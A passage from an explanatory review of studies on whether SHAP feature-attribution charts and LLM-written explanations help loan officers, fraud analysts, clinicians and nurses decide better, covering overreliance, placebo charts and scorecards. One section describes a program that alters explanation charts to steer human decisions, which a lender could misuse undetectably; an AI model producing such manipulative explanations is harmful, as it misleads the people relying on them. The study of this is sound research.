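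Even the novices in that study were data scientists. The two experiments by Collaris and colleagues had more general participants. Those who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right. Each extra unit of self-reported AI knowledge was associated with a score 0.023 lower, where a score of 1 means every answer was right. This may be because they skimmed, but the experiments didn't examine that.

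General education seems to help people read these charts more than a technical background does. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people with more education did better both on statements the charts settled and on those the charts left open. A background in science or technology helped only with the settled statements, on which people who had one averaged 2.74 out of 4, compared with 2.46 for the rest. Technical training may therefore help people read what a chart shows without helping them notice what it leaves out.

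None of these studies tested nurses, social workers or fraud analysts on cases from their own work. These professionals know far more about their cases than the participants knew about Boston houses. That knowledge could help them notice a bar that makes no sense, but it could also lead them to read more into a chart than it shows, as people did with the crime rate.

### What the quizzes measure and miss

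The quizzes mostly measure whether people can read a chart as its designers intended, and the intended reading is not always correct. One question from Collaris and colleagues asked which features would put the price above a certain value if the model considered them. Participants were presumably meant to add those features' bars to the average prediction. In the original loan example, adding the missed payment's 26.25 points to the average of 22.5 gives 48.75, but the expected score when only the missed payment is known is 45. The sum is higher because the bar includes a share of the interaction with debt.

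Participants also had to say which features would increase the predicted price if the model didn't consider them. The obvious answer, the features with negative bars, can also be wrong, because leaving out a feature with a positive bar sometimes raises the prediction. In the example where the missed payment had a SHAP value of +1.5, leaving out the payment record would raise the expected score from 30 to 33. A participant who knew this could have lost marks for it, which might partly explain why people who knew more about AI scored slightly lower.

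The quizzes don't cover some common misunderstandings. The nine questions by Collaris and colleagues don't test whether people know that SHAP compares a house with a reference group, that another group would produce different bars, or that a factor with no bar can still have an effect. The questions in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* don't either, although very few participants there said that the average prediction had helped them.

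A quiz format can also make people look more careful than they would be at work. Both Collaris et al. and Xuan et al. offered "cannot tell" as an answer, which reminds people that a chart has limits. A screener reading about a child has only a few minutes and gets no such reminder.

Other tests require more than the job does. Participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues had to predict a model's score for an applicant it hadn't scored, which a loan officer rarely has to do. The officer already has the score and has to decide whether to follow it. An officer who can't predict the model's scores might still notice that the longest bar refers to a debt the applicant has already repaid. And an officer who reads every bar correctly could still refuse an applicant who would have repaid the loan.

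## Do these explanations improve decisions?

Reading a chart correctly helps a loan officer only if it leads to better decisions. Researchers test this in different ways. Some measure how many decisions are correct or how long they take. Others record how often people accept the model's advice, how confident they feel or how satisfied they are with the display. A few measure overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong. A chart can make people more confident and more satisfied without improving their decisions.

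Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. The officer can only approve or refuse, so going against wrong advice always gives the right decision.

| | Without a chart | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| All advice followed | 70 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

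A study of acceptance would report a rise from 70% to 86%, and the officer would probably feel surer too, having disagreed with the model less often. But the number of correct decisions hasn't changed. The officer would have made more correct decisions, 80, by ignoring the file and the chart and agreeing with the model every time.

### Three fraud analysts and a stopwatch

Jesus and colleagues measured how accurately and quickly three professional fraud analysts at the online retailer judged payments. The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

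| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP values | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

Accuracy was almost nine points higher with SHAP values in the last two rows, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first row shows that the analysts did at least as well with no model at all. The score may have been unhelpful because every payment came from the band in which the model is unsure. The analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or boredom could have affected the later results.

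The clearest gain was in speed. At these averages, an analyst could review about 79 payments an hour with the score and SHAP values, compared with about 60 with the data alone. The score accounts for all of that gain, since adding the SHAP values made each review about a second slower. A retailer might accept a few more mistakes for the extra reviews, but it would need to know what a missed fraud costs.

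The choice of comparison group can also make explanations look more useful than they are. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people made more accurate decisions when they saw an AI's predictions, and adding explanations gave no conclusive further benefit. Without a group that saw only the predictions, the gain in accuracy would have seemed to come from the explanations.

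### Students checking alerts

A small study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) therefore also tested whether any difference was too small to matter. Its 102 undergraduate participants checked a model's predictions that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten predictions using five features and the model's confidence score, then judged each again with SHAP values added.

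The students were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% of the time with them. The test ruled out a true difference of five percentage points or more. In a separate set of cases, the students reported about the same mental effort with and without SHAP values.

Five features are easy to take in without help, so Weerts and colleagues used 13 in another experiment. In it, 57 people, mainly graduate and PhD students, checked predictions about school pupils' mathematics results. SHAP values again made no significant difference, but the estimate was so imprecise that they could have halved the odds of a right answer or more than doubled them.

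The SHAP values did change how people reasoned. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a large bar for absences. In written reflections on the first experiment, students said that they took an intuitive explanation as a sign that the prediction was right. If an explanation seemed odd, they typically adjusted the model's confidence score up or down. These are sensible ways to use a chart, but they did not change accuracy. How intuitive an explanation seems is not a reliable guide to whether the prediction is right.

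### A placebo chart

Any official-looking chart might have the same effect. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested this with a placebo, a bar chart of random numbers. In each of ten rounds, their 796 online participants saw charts for two models that predict Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both had to predict New York prices, so the New York model was always the right choice.

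Some participants saw SHAP values, and others saw either the coefficients of a linear model (ridge or lasso) or the random numbers. The models used either 19 numeric features or a larger set that included yes-or-no columns.

| Chart | 19 numeric features | Larger set | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
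| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

SHAP values beat the placebo by about seven points overall, but most of that gain came from the larger set of features. With the 19 numeric features, ridge coefficients did best. The 60.2% accuracy with random charts is surprising because those charts contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some participants picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples.

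Without the placebo, a reader would compare the 69.5% with the 50% expected from guessing and see a gain of almost 20 points instead of nine. The result is the best evidence among these early trials that the content of a SHAP chart can help. However, choosing between two models is a task for a manager who is buying one, while a loan officer already has a model and has to decide about an applicant.

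### Eight kinds of SHAP chart

The most thorough recent test of SHAP charts is by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. Thirty-seven people reviewed cases 3,735 times, using five datasets covering card payments, two kinds of credit, income and health in pregnancy. They saw a risk score and, in most reviews, an explanation from one of eight SHAP variants, which differ in the values they substitute for absent features. After each case they chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called any explanation they had seen clear or confusing.

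The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same result as with no explanation, and a higher number means more correct decisions or higher confidence. Clarity can't be compared with seeing no explanation, so 1 means the same clarity as the average explanation.

| Source of the substituted values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
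| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal sampling, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Cases altered to change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with a particular output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the variants reliably changed accuracy, but three of them raised confidence considerably, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. If a person would otherwise feel strongly confident about 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that to about 51%. The variant in the last row also raised confidence, though by less, and participants tended to find it confusing, which suggests that a chart can make people feel surer even when they don't understand it.

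No variant made the typical review faster. Reviews took about 16% longer with the zeros and 11% longer with values drawn evenly from the range. Technical quality scores, which developers use to compare explanation methods, did not predict which charts people would find clear. A lender therefore learns little from a supplier's advertised scores about whether its staff will find the chart clear.

The accuracy results do not rule out a real effect in either direction. The highest odds ratio, 1.19, would raise a person's accuracy from 70% to about 74%, but the margin of error runs from roughly 65% to 80%. If the software divided the reviews evenly, each variant had only about 415 reviews. A study needs around 1,250 independent decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%.

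The participants also knew more about the technique than most decision makers do. Eighteen rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, and 25 already knew about Shapley values. Only five were professional fraud analysts, and they were quicker in a typical review but no more accurate than the others.

Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, as did six of the seven on the earlier study of three analysts. A vendor has no obvious reason to want a finding that explanations don't improve accuracy, so this conflict of interest makes the result more believable, if anything.

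### Confidence is not overreliance

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They infer this from higher confidence and unchanged accuracy. They did not report a comparison of how often people followed wrong scores with and without an explanation, which would test for the bias directly.

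Their analysis does control for the size of the score's error. People were right much less often when the score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). This suggests that they relied on the score, although the cases the model gets wrong may also be harder for people. But the analysis estimates this effect across reviews with and without explanations together, so it can't show that the charts made anyone rely on the score more. The researchers have published the individual reviews, so someone else could check.

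Higher confidence could be harmless if people feel surer about decisions they would have made anyway. It becomes a problem if a fraud analyst decides alone on a doubtful payment they would otherwise have passed to a senior colleague. The study can't show whether this happens because participants had no option to pass a case on.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy. People answered difficult questions, saw an AI's answer and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence grew over the three steps. They would have scored far higher by copying the AI, which they had been told was right about 76% of the time.

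### Doctors who moved towards the advice

Some of the most encouraging results for SHAP concern acceptance. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases, then decided again after receiving a model's advice. Each clinician saw the advice in three formats: alone, with a SHAP chart, and with both a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation.

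The main measure was weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a doctor plans two units of blood, the model recommends four and the doctor changes the order to three, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

| Average result | Advice only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
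|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

All four measures rose with SHAP and rose again with the interpretation, but the effect on acceptance varied widely between groups of doctors. The weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP in emergency departments, but only from 0.48 to 0.50 in surgical departments. Senior staff gave the advice the least weight when it came without an explanation, at 0.34, but this rose to 0.57 with SHAP. These groups were small, so the exact figures could easily differ in another hospital.

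None of the measures depends on whether the advice was right. The doctor who went from two units to three would get a weight of 0.5 if the patient needed four units and the change improved the decision. The weight would be the same if two was correct and the change wasted a unit of blood and exposed the patient to an unnecessary transfusion.

If a model is usually right, an explanation chart that makes doctors accept more of its advice can improve decisions on average, even if it doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong. For example, if the model is right 80% of the time and the chart makes doctors equally more likely to accept right and wrong advice, it corrects four decisions for every wrong one it adds. A placebo chart or a persuasive colour scheme that increased acceptance by the same amount would have the same benefit. But doctors review the advice to catch the one case in five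 where the model is wrong, and they catch fewer of these cases when they accept more wrong advice.

The high ratings for trust and satisfaction don't show that explanations improve decisions either. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier experiment in which how useful doctors found an explanation did not correlate with how much it influenced their prescribing. A hospital that asks staff which display they prefer may therefore learn little about how the displays affect treatment.

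### When the advice is wrong

To measure overreliance, researchers have to include wrong advice and count how often people follow it. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) used this method with AI models that were right 80% of the time. People who made referral decisions without AI were right in 51% of cases, and those who saw AI predictions were more accurate, with or without explanations. But people who saw a feature-importance chart agreed with 92% of the wrong predictions, compared with 77% for those who saw no explanation.

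The confidence results only hint at this kind of harm, and the evidence for it is still thin. The published spread of the answers fits each person having seen a single wrong prediction per display, so one unusually convincing mistake could account for much of the difference. In a more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those explanations were written in ordinary language, so a SHAP chart might do better or worse.

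Neither experiment found that explanations helped people notice the model's mistakes, and a SHAP chart looks just as complete when the score is wrong.

### Nurses and their schedules

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how easily an explanation can get credit for improvements that have other causes. It describes a system that scheduled shifts for 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan. Compared with six months of manual scheduling, the time needed for a monthly schedule fell from 32 hours to six, the error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%, and nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

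The system also showed nurses SHAP values, and 82 nurses (52.6%) looked at them regularly (at least once per schedule). Those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.456). Shia and colleagues argue that the explanations were essential to the system's success and that staff would probably not have kept using it without them.

The study can't support that claim, because the hospital introduced the explanations together with new scheduling software and had no group that got one without the other. The software alone could account for the savings in time and errors. It also distributed night and weekend shifts more fairly, which could by itself explain why nurses were happier. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may simply be more willing to look at the charts.

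Nobody tested whether the nurses understood the explanations, although all of them had an hour of training that covered SHAP. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, while 82 said they looked at them regularly. Some nurses may have needed only one look, and others may have been polite about a system they liked.

Even a nurse who read the chart perfectly would not learn exactly why she got a particular night shift. The SHAP values explain a model that predicts how much work each nurse can take on. A separate program then draws up the schedule by balancing those predictions against staffing rules, colleagues' requests and fairness. One manager reported fewer complaints since being able to show nurses the SHAP explanation. That is useful to a manager, but nurses may stop complaining without learning why they got their shifts.

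Hospital research more generally has the same gap. In the 31 evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, explanations usually raised clinicians' trust and their confidence in a diagnosis, but they also often increased mental effort and failed to match how clinicians reason. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians, too few to detect a modest change in accuracy unless each judged a great many cases.

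### More accurate decisions from less accurate charts

In some experiments, changing the explanation improved decisions. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes a program that learns how people respond to explanations and then alters the charts to steer people towards better decisions. In three of four tasks, people who saw the altered charts were more accurate than those who saw genuine SHAP or LIME charts. In the fourth, about toxic comments, people were already right more than 80% of the time.

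The altered charts worked better because they were designed to influence people rather than to describe the model. A lender could use the same program to steer its loan officers towards approving more expensive loans, and the officers could not tell from the bars. A chart of altered numbers also cannot justify a decision to an applicant or a court, however much it helps the officer.

### When people did better than the model

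The strongest positive result comes from *1 + 1 > 2?*, a 2025 field experiment on real loans in which a large Asian microloan company varied what its human evaluators saw. Evaluators who received only a large amount of information about borrowers, or only explanations, did not improve on the machine's own decisions. Those who received both achieved a significantly lower default rate than the machine alone.

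Few explanations help people make more accurate decisions than the model alone, which is a much harder test than outperforming an unaided person. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral written explanations and lower with two other versions that varied in persuasiveness. The loan experiment is more realistic than most because its outcome was whether actual borrowers repaid.

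The machine generated the explanations, but they may not have been SHAP charts. A lender can always reduce defaults by rejecting more applicants, so a lower default rate is a clear improvement only if the evaluators did not reject many more people who would have repaid.

A plausible reason for the result is that the evaluators could check the information in the explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI, and that the ones that do let people verify its advice. The fraud analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues also wanted explanations they could easily check against other data about the payment or their team's usual practice.

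The applicant with 60 points shows how this could work. The SHAP chart attributes 26.25 points to a missed payment. An officer who has only the chart can agree or disagree with the model, but has no new information to base the decision on and can't tell from the chart that the score is wrong. An officer who has only the 40-page file may never reach the bank letter on page 31, which says that the payment went missing because of the bank's error. An officer who has both can see that the missed payment has the longest bar, look for it in the file and find the letter.

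## Do written explanations or other methods serve these readers better?

The officer who found the bank's letter needed to know only that the missed payment counted most. A sentence could have conveyed this as well as a bar chart, and if the model had been simple enough, the officer could have read it directly from the model.

### Sentences instead of bars

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared charts with sentences as explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They used SHAP and occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one factor to a baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how much the prediction changes. For the loan applicant, occlusion-1 shows that removing one problem would save 40 points and removing the other would save 30.

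In the cancer study, the baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex. One fictional patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with several symptoms, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her written explanation began "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)" and listed five more effects in the same form. The wording is easy to follow, but the six effects add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her predicted risk. Each figure is correct on its own, but they overlap because the factors interact, like the loan applicant's two problems.

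The analysis covered 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, who each saw explanations for four patients. Half compared SHAP charts with occlusion charts, and the other half compared SHAP charts with occlusion sentences. They rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood each explanation.

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
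| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public rated SHAP charts and occlusion charts about the same, and rated sentences about a point higher than either. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than method, perhaps because some people find graphs hard to read. The students' ratings support this less well. They rated occlusion charts as highly as sentences, although only the sentences scored higher than the SHAP charts by a statistically significant margin.

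The participants also had to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With SHAP, a typical member of the public would be right about 32% of the time and a typical student 24%. With occlusion-1, the figures were 24% and 39%, and only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing. These results are poor, given that a description of what the percentages meant had appeared above every explanation on the previous page. There is no sign that the sentences improved people's understanding, although they made people feel that they understood more.

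Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP explanations in sentences because they could not find a simple wording that would represent SHAP fairly. Others have since tried. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts gave their highest ratings to charts of symptoms combined with written summaries. Respondents in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) found written data stories more accessible and coherent than SHAP plots. The 63 clinicians who saw advice about blood products also accepted more of it when a clinical interpretation accompanied the SHAP chart. None of these results shows that readers made better decisions.

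### From SHAP values to a paragraph

Developers increasingly use language models to put SHAP values into words. For the loan applicant, it would work like this:

1. SHAP software calculates the contributions, +26.25 for the missed payment and +11.25 for the debt, from an average of 22.5.
2. A program picks the largest contributions, often just three.
3. The program inserts them into a prompt, along with a description of the data, a note on what SHAP values mean, the applicant's details, the score, the threshold for approval and instructions about style and length.
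4. The language model writes the paragraph.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. One forecast was 175.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh), close to the average of 177.4. Its SHAP values showed that the time of year had added 24.0 kWh, while consumption six weeks and one week earlier had subtracted 13.5 and 11.8. GPT-4o reported all three contributions correctly, but wrote that seasonal factors had raised the forecast "slightly", although theirs was the largest contribution. It then advised that the reader could "reasonably trust the prediction" and allow a margin of 25 kWh. The SHAP values contained no information about reliability, so the model had based this advice on the average errors in its prompt. The household used almost 33 kWh more than forecast.

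Factors can be left out before the language model starts writing. In the flood-insurance example, the three largest contributions partly cancel out, so a faithful paragraph about them would account for only 11% of the difference between the model's output for the property and the average. A longer list of factors helps. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system whose written explanations covered about 94% of the total SHAP weight.

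Other errors come from the language model. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured them with data on loan applicants, employees, school pupils and law students. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each dataset and had five language models explain the decisions from the three largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the texts gave the correct feature values, direction of each contribution and order of importance.

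| Language model | Values | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Having no checking account, for example, lowered the predicted risk of some German loan applicants, but it sounds like a bad sign, and GPT-4o mini described it as one every time. It also wrongly described one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. GPT-4o mini did not treat the sexes differently, but more women than men had that much experience, so it got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

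Some of the reasons the language models gave were invented. For a third of the school pupils, the three largest contributions all pointed towards passing, but the model still had to explain why the pupil needed remedial classes. Two of the models presented strengths as weaknesses, so pupils who had never failed a class read "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The threshold may partly explain this, because the school assigned classes to anyone with a predicted risk of failing above 10%. If the average predicted risk was higher than that, a pupil could have a below-average risk and still be over the threshold, even if no factor raised their risk.

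A written explanation can also add a cause that is not in the model's data. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) gives a sample explanation that describes a patient's high level of a liver enzyme as "possibly due to alcohol use", although the data had no column for drinking. A doctor would recognise the remark as general medical knowledge, but a patient might conclude that the hospital thinks they drink too much.

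ContextualSHAP is a program that sends the SHAP values, the chart and plain descriptions of each feature to ChatGPT. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own, so the prompt now defines both. Dwiyanti and colleagues tested the program with five laypeople and two doctors, who rated how understandable the explanations were from 1 to 5.

| | Chart only | Chart and basic text | Chart and ContextualSHAP text |
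|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

This was a pilot with seven participants, and nobody checked what they had understood. Even the best text got a middling rating from the laypeople. The doctors cared more about brevity. Each text took about 15 seconds to produce, a quarter of the time a fraud analyst has for a payment, so a retailer would have to prepare it before the analyst opened the case.

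Software can catch some of the errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each factor's value, direction and rank from a text, compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch for correction. The checker would catch the reversed work experience but not the remark about alcohol, because a SHAP table doesn't list causes. A lender with few factors could use fixed sentences with blanks for the numbers instead of a language model. These sentences cannot reverse a sign unless a programmer has made a mistake.

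### A test with simulated readers

An accurate, well-written explanation could still fail to help its reader. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with 60 of the electricity forecasts. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of a kind that had scored highly for quality in earlier work. No people took part, and the same two models acted as the non-expert readers, making 2,730 judgments, some with the explanations and some without. They always saw the input data and usually the SHAP values too.

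| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in an experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing the inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge errors after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from false data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

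Only the result in the last row was statistically significant. For that task, the researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with figures that made no sense for the season. The explanations described the resulting SHAP values accurately without indicating that anything was wrong, and the simulated readers noticed half as many bad forecasts.

The placebo was an explanation of a different week's forecast. The simulated readers were right 45.8% of the time with it, about the same as with the genuine text. Their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the genuine text and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The evidence for that is weaker than they suggest, since the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

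It is hard to know how much of this applies to people, because a language model can read a table of nine SHAP values without help and so has less to gain from a paragraph than a nurse does. The study also can't rule out moderate benefits on the first four tasks. But the failure with false data doesn't depend on the readers being simulated. If the bank had wrongly recorded the loan applicant's missed payment, a faithful paragraph would repeat the error. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text, so that readers don't overlook it.

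### What heart specialists preferred

Ratings also depend on the reader, and heart specialists in one study liked the SHAP bar chart. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype warning system. The system uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to suddenly worsen. Everyone saw the same patient's prediction with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and an anchor. An anchor is an if-then rule that gives conditions under which the model makes a particular prediction. Here, the conditions were two blood values that put the patient in the high-risk band.

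| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | What participants would use it for | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 1.26 | Quick overview, routine checks | No normal ranges or trends over time |
| Counterfactuals | 2.20 | Doubtful cases, what-if questions, teaching | Too many numbers, impossible changes |
| Anchor | 2.53 | Quick thresholds, letters to family doctors | Too simple, nothing new to a specialist |

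Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. It is unclear whether they preferred the method or its bar chart, because the counterfactuals were shown as a table of numbers and the anchor as text. One cardiologist said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text". This doesn't necessarily contradict the cancer study, since cardiologists look at charts all day and have little time, while a member of the public reading about one patient has time to read six sentences.

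The participants had heard a short introduction to each explanation, but seven were still unsure at some point what the SHAP chart meant. Six at first read the three counterfactual examples as a patient's progress over time. Some also saw the counterfactuals as a guide to treatment. One cardiologist said they showed which therapies to pursue, while another warned that they might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise haemoglobin. One of the suggested sodium levels would have killed the patient. A program can exclude impossible values, but a counterfactual may still change a value that is a marker of the disease and not a cause.

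Ten participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical judgment, which may be part of why they liked it. They saw only one patient and made no decisions, so the ranking doesn't show which explanation would help them spot a false alarm. Eight wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default, with the counterfactuals available with a click. That would suit a busy ward, provided the hospital restricts the counterfactuals to changes that make medical sense.

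### Models that a reader can check by hand

The loan example has needed two orders of arrival, a reference group and several tables to explain a model with four lines. The lender could have shown the officer the model itself, in the form of a scorecard:

| Line | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant | 10 | 10 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 20 |
| High debt | 10 | 10 |
| Both of these problems | 20 | 20 |
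| Total (approve if below 35) | | 60 |

An officer can answer what-if questions by crossing out lines. If the applicant didn't have high debt, they would lose the 10 points for debt and the 20 points for having both problems, and would pass with 30. Nobody has to choose a reference group, and the interaction has its own line.

Lenders can make such a card from data by fitting a simple model and rounding its weights. Suppose a regression starts at −3 in log-odds and adds 1.1 for a missed payment, 0.6 for high debt and 0.5 for less than a year at the current address. Dividing these weights by 0.5 and rounding gives 2, 1 and 1 points. An applicant with all three has 4 points, which corresponds to log-odds of −1 and a 27% risk of default. The unrounded model gives 31%. Lenders can use past loans to check whether such differences lead to worse decisions.

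Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped calculate the ranges of weights for COMPAS, is the best-known advocate of using models like this for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched a complex model in every respect would be the model, and the lender could use it instead. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong or incomplete somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that simple models have to be less accurate. When the data is a table with meaningful columns, a carefully built simple model often predicts about as well as a complex one, so a lender should try one first. Haas and colleagues likewise recommend models that need no separate explanation wherever feasible.

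SHAP values divide the score exactly, so they are incomplete rather than wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP explanations agreed with the model's prediction in all 50 cases checked. The efficiency axiom guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence against Rudin's objection that an explanation leaves things out.

The case for simple models is weaker for some tasks. A scan or a recording has no short list of columns to award points for, and a complex model may be far more accurate. Even with a table, accuracy might depend on dozens of interactions, each needing its own line on the card. A lender can only find out how much accuracy a simple model would lose by building both kinds and comparing them. If the complex one prevents many more defaults, the lender has to weigh that against what its officers and applicants could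 no longer check.

A simple formula can also be hard to understand. The Colorado child-welfare model was as simple in form as a scorecard, yet the screeners struggled to understand its input variables. To help them, the developers would have had to find a few variables that made sense to a social worker and still predicted well. Rounding the coefficients would not have helped. Such a model may exist, because many different models can be about equally accurate, but there is no guarantee. Like a SHAP chart, a credit scorecard also doesn't show what causes people to default.

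Readers sometimes prefer an explanation of a complex model to a model they can read directly. Bergomi and colleagues had ten clinicians judge whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. For each of ten patients, the clinicians saw two explanations of a complex model, one from SHAP and one from a small decision tree, along with a Bayesian network, which links factors through probabilities and needs no separate explanation. They liked SHAP best for its simplicity. Half the predictions they saw were wrong, yet they agreed with 86% on average, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even with three explanations. A scorecard might have done better than a Bayesian network, which takes some training to read, but the experiment didn't include one.

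### A notice for the applicant

A lender that keeps its complex model can still explain the SHAP chart better. The most useful evidence on how to do this is in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). The researchers first interviewed nine laypeople, who often drew conclusions that an explanation didn't support. Adding explanations to the screen did not reliably correct these mistakes, and some people used the new chart to confirm their misreading of the old one.

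The researchers then ran an experiment with 316 people about applications for a higher credit card limit, in which half saw SHAP charts. One group had only the chart and a brief note. A second could question a chatbot that pointed out when the chart couldn't answer a question and why. A third had a chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone later took a test on new applicants without the chatbot.

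| Support | All ten questions | Six questions that the chart can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and note | 49% | 37% |
| Chatbot explains the chart's limits | 62% | 50% |
| Chatbot also gives a fitting explanation | 76% | 73% |

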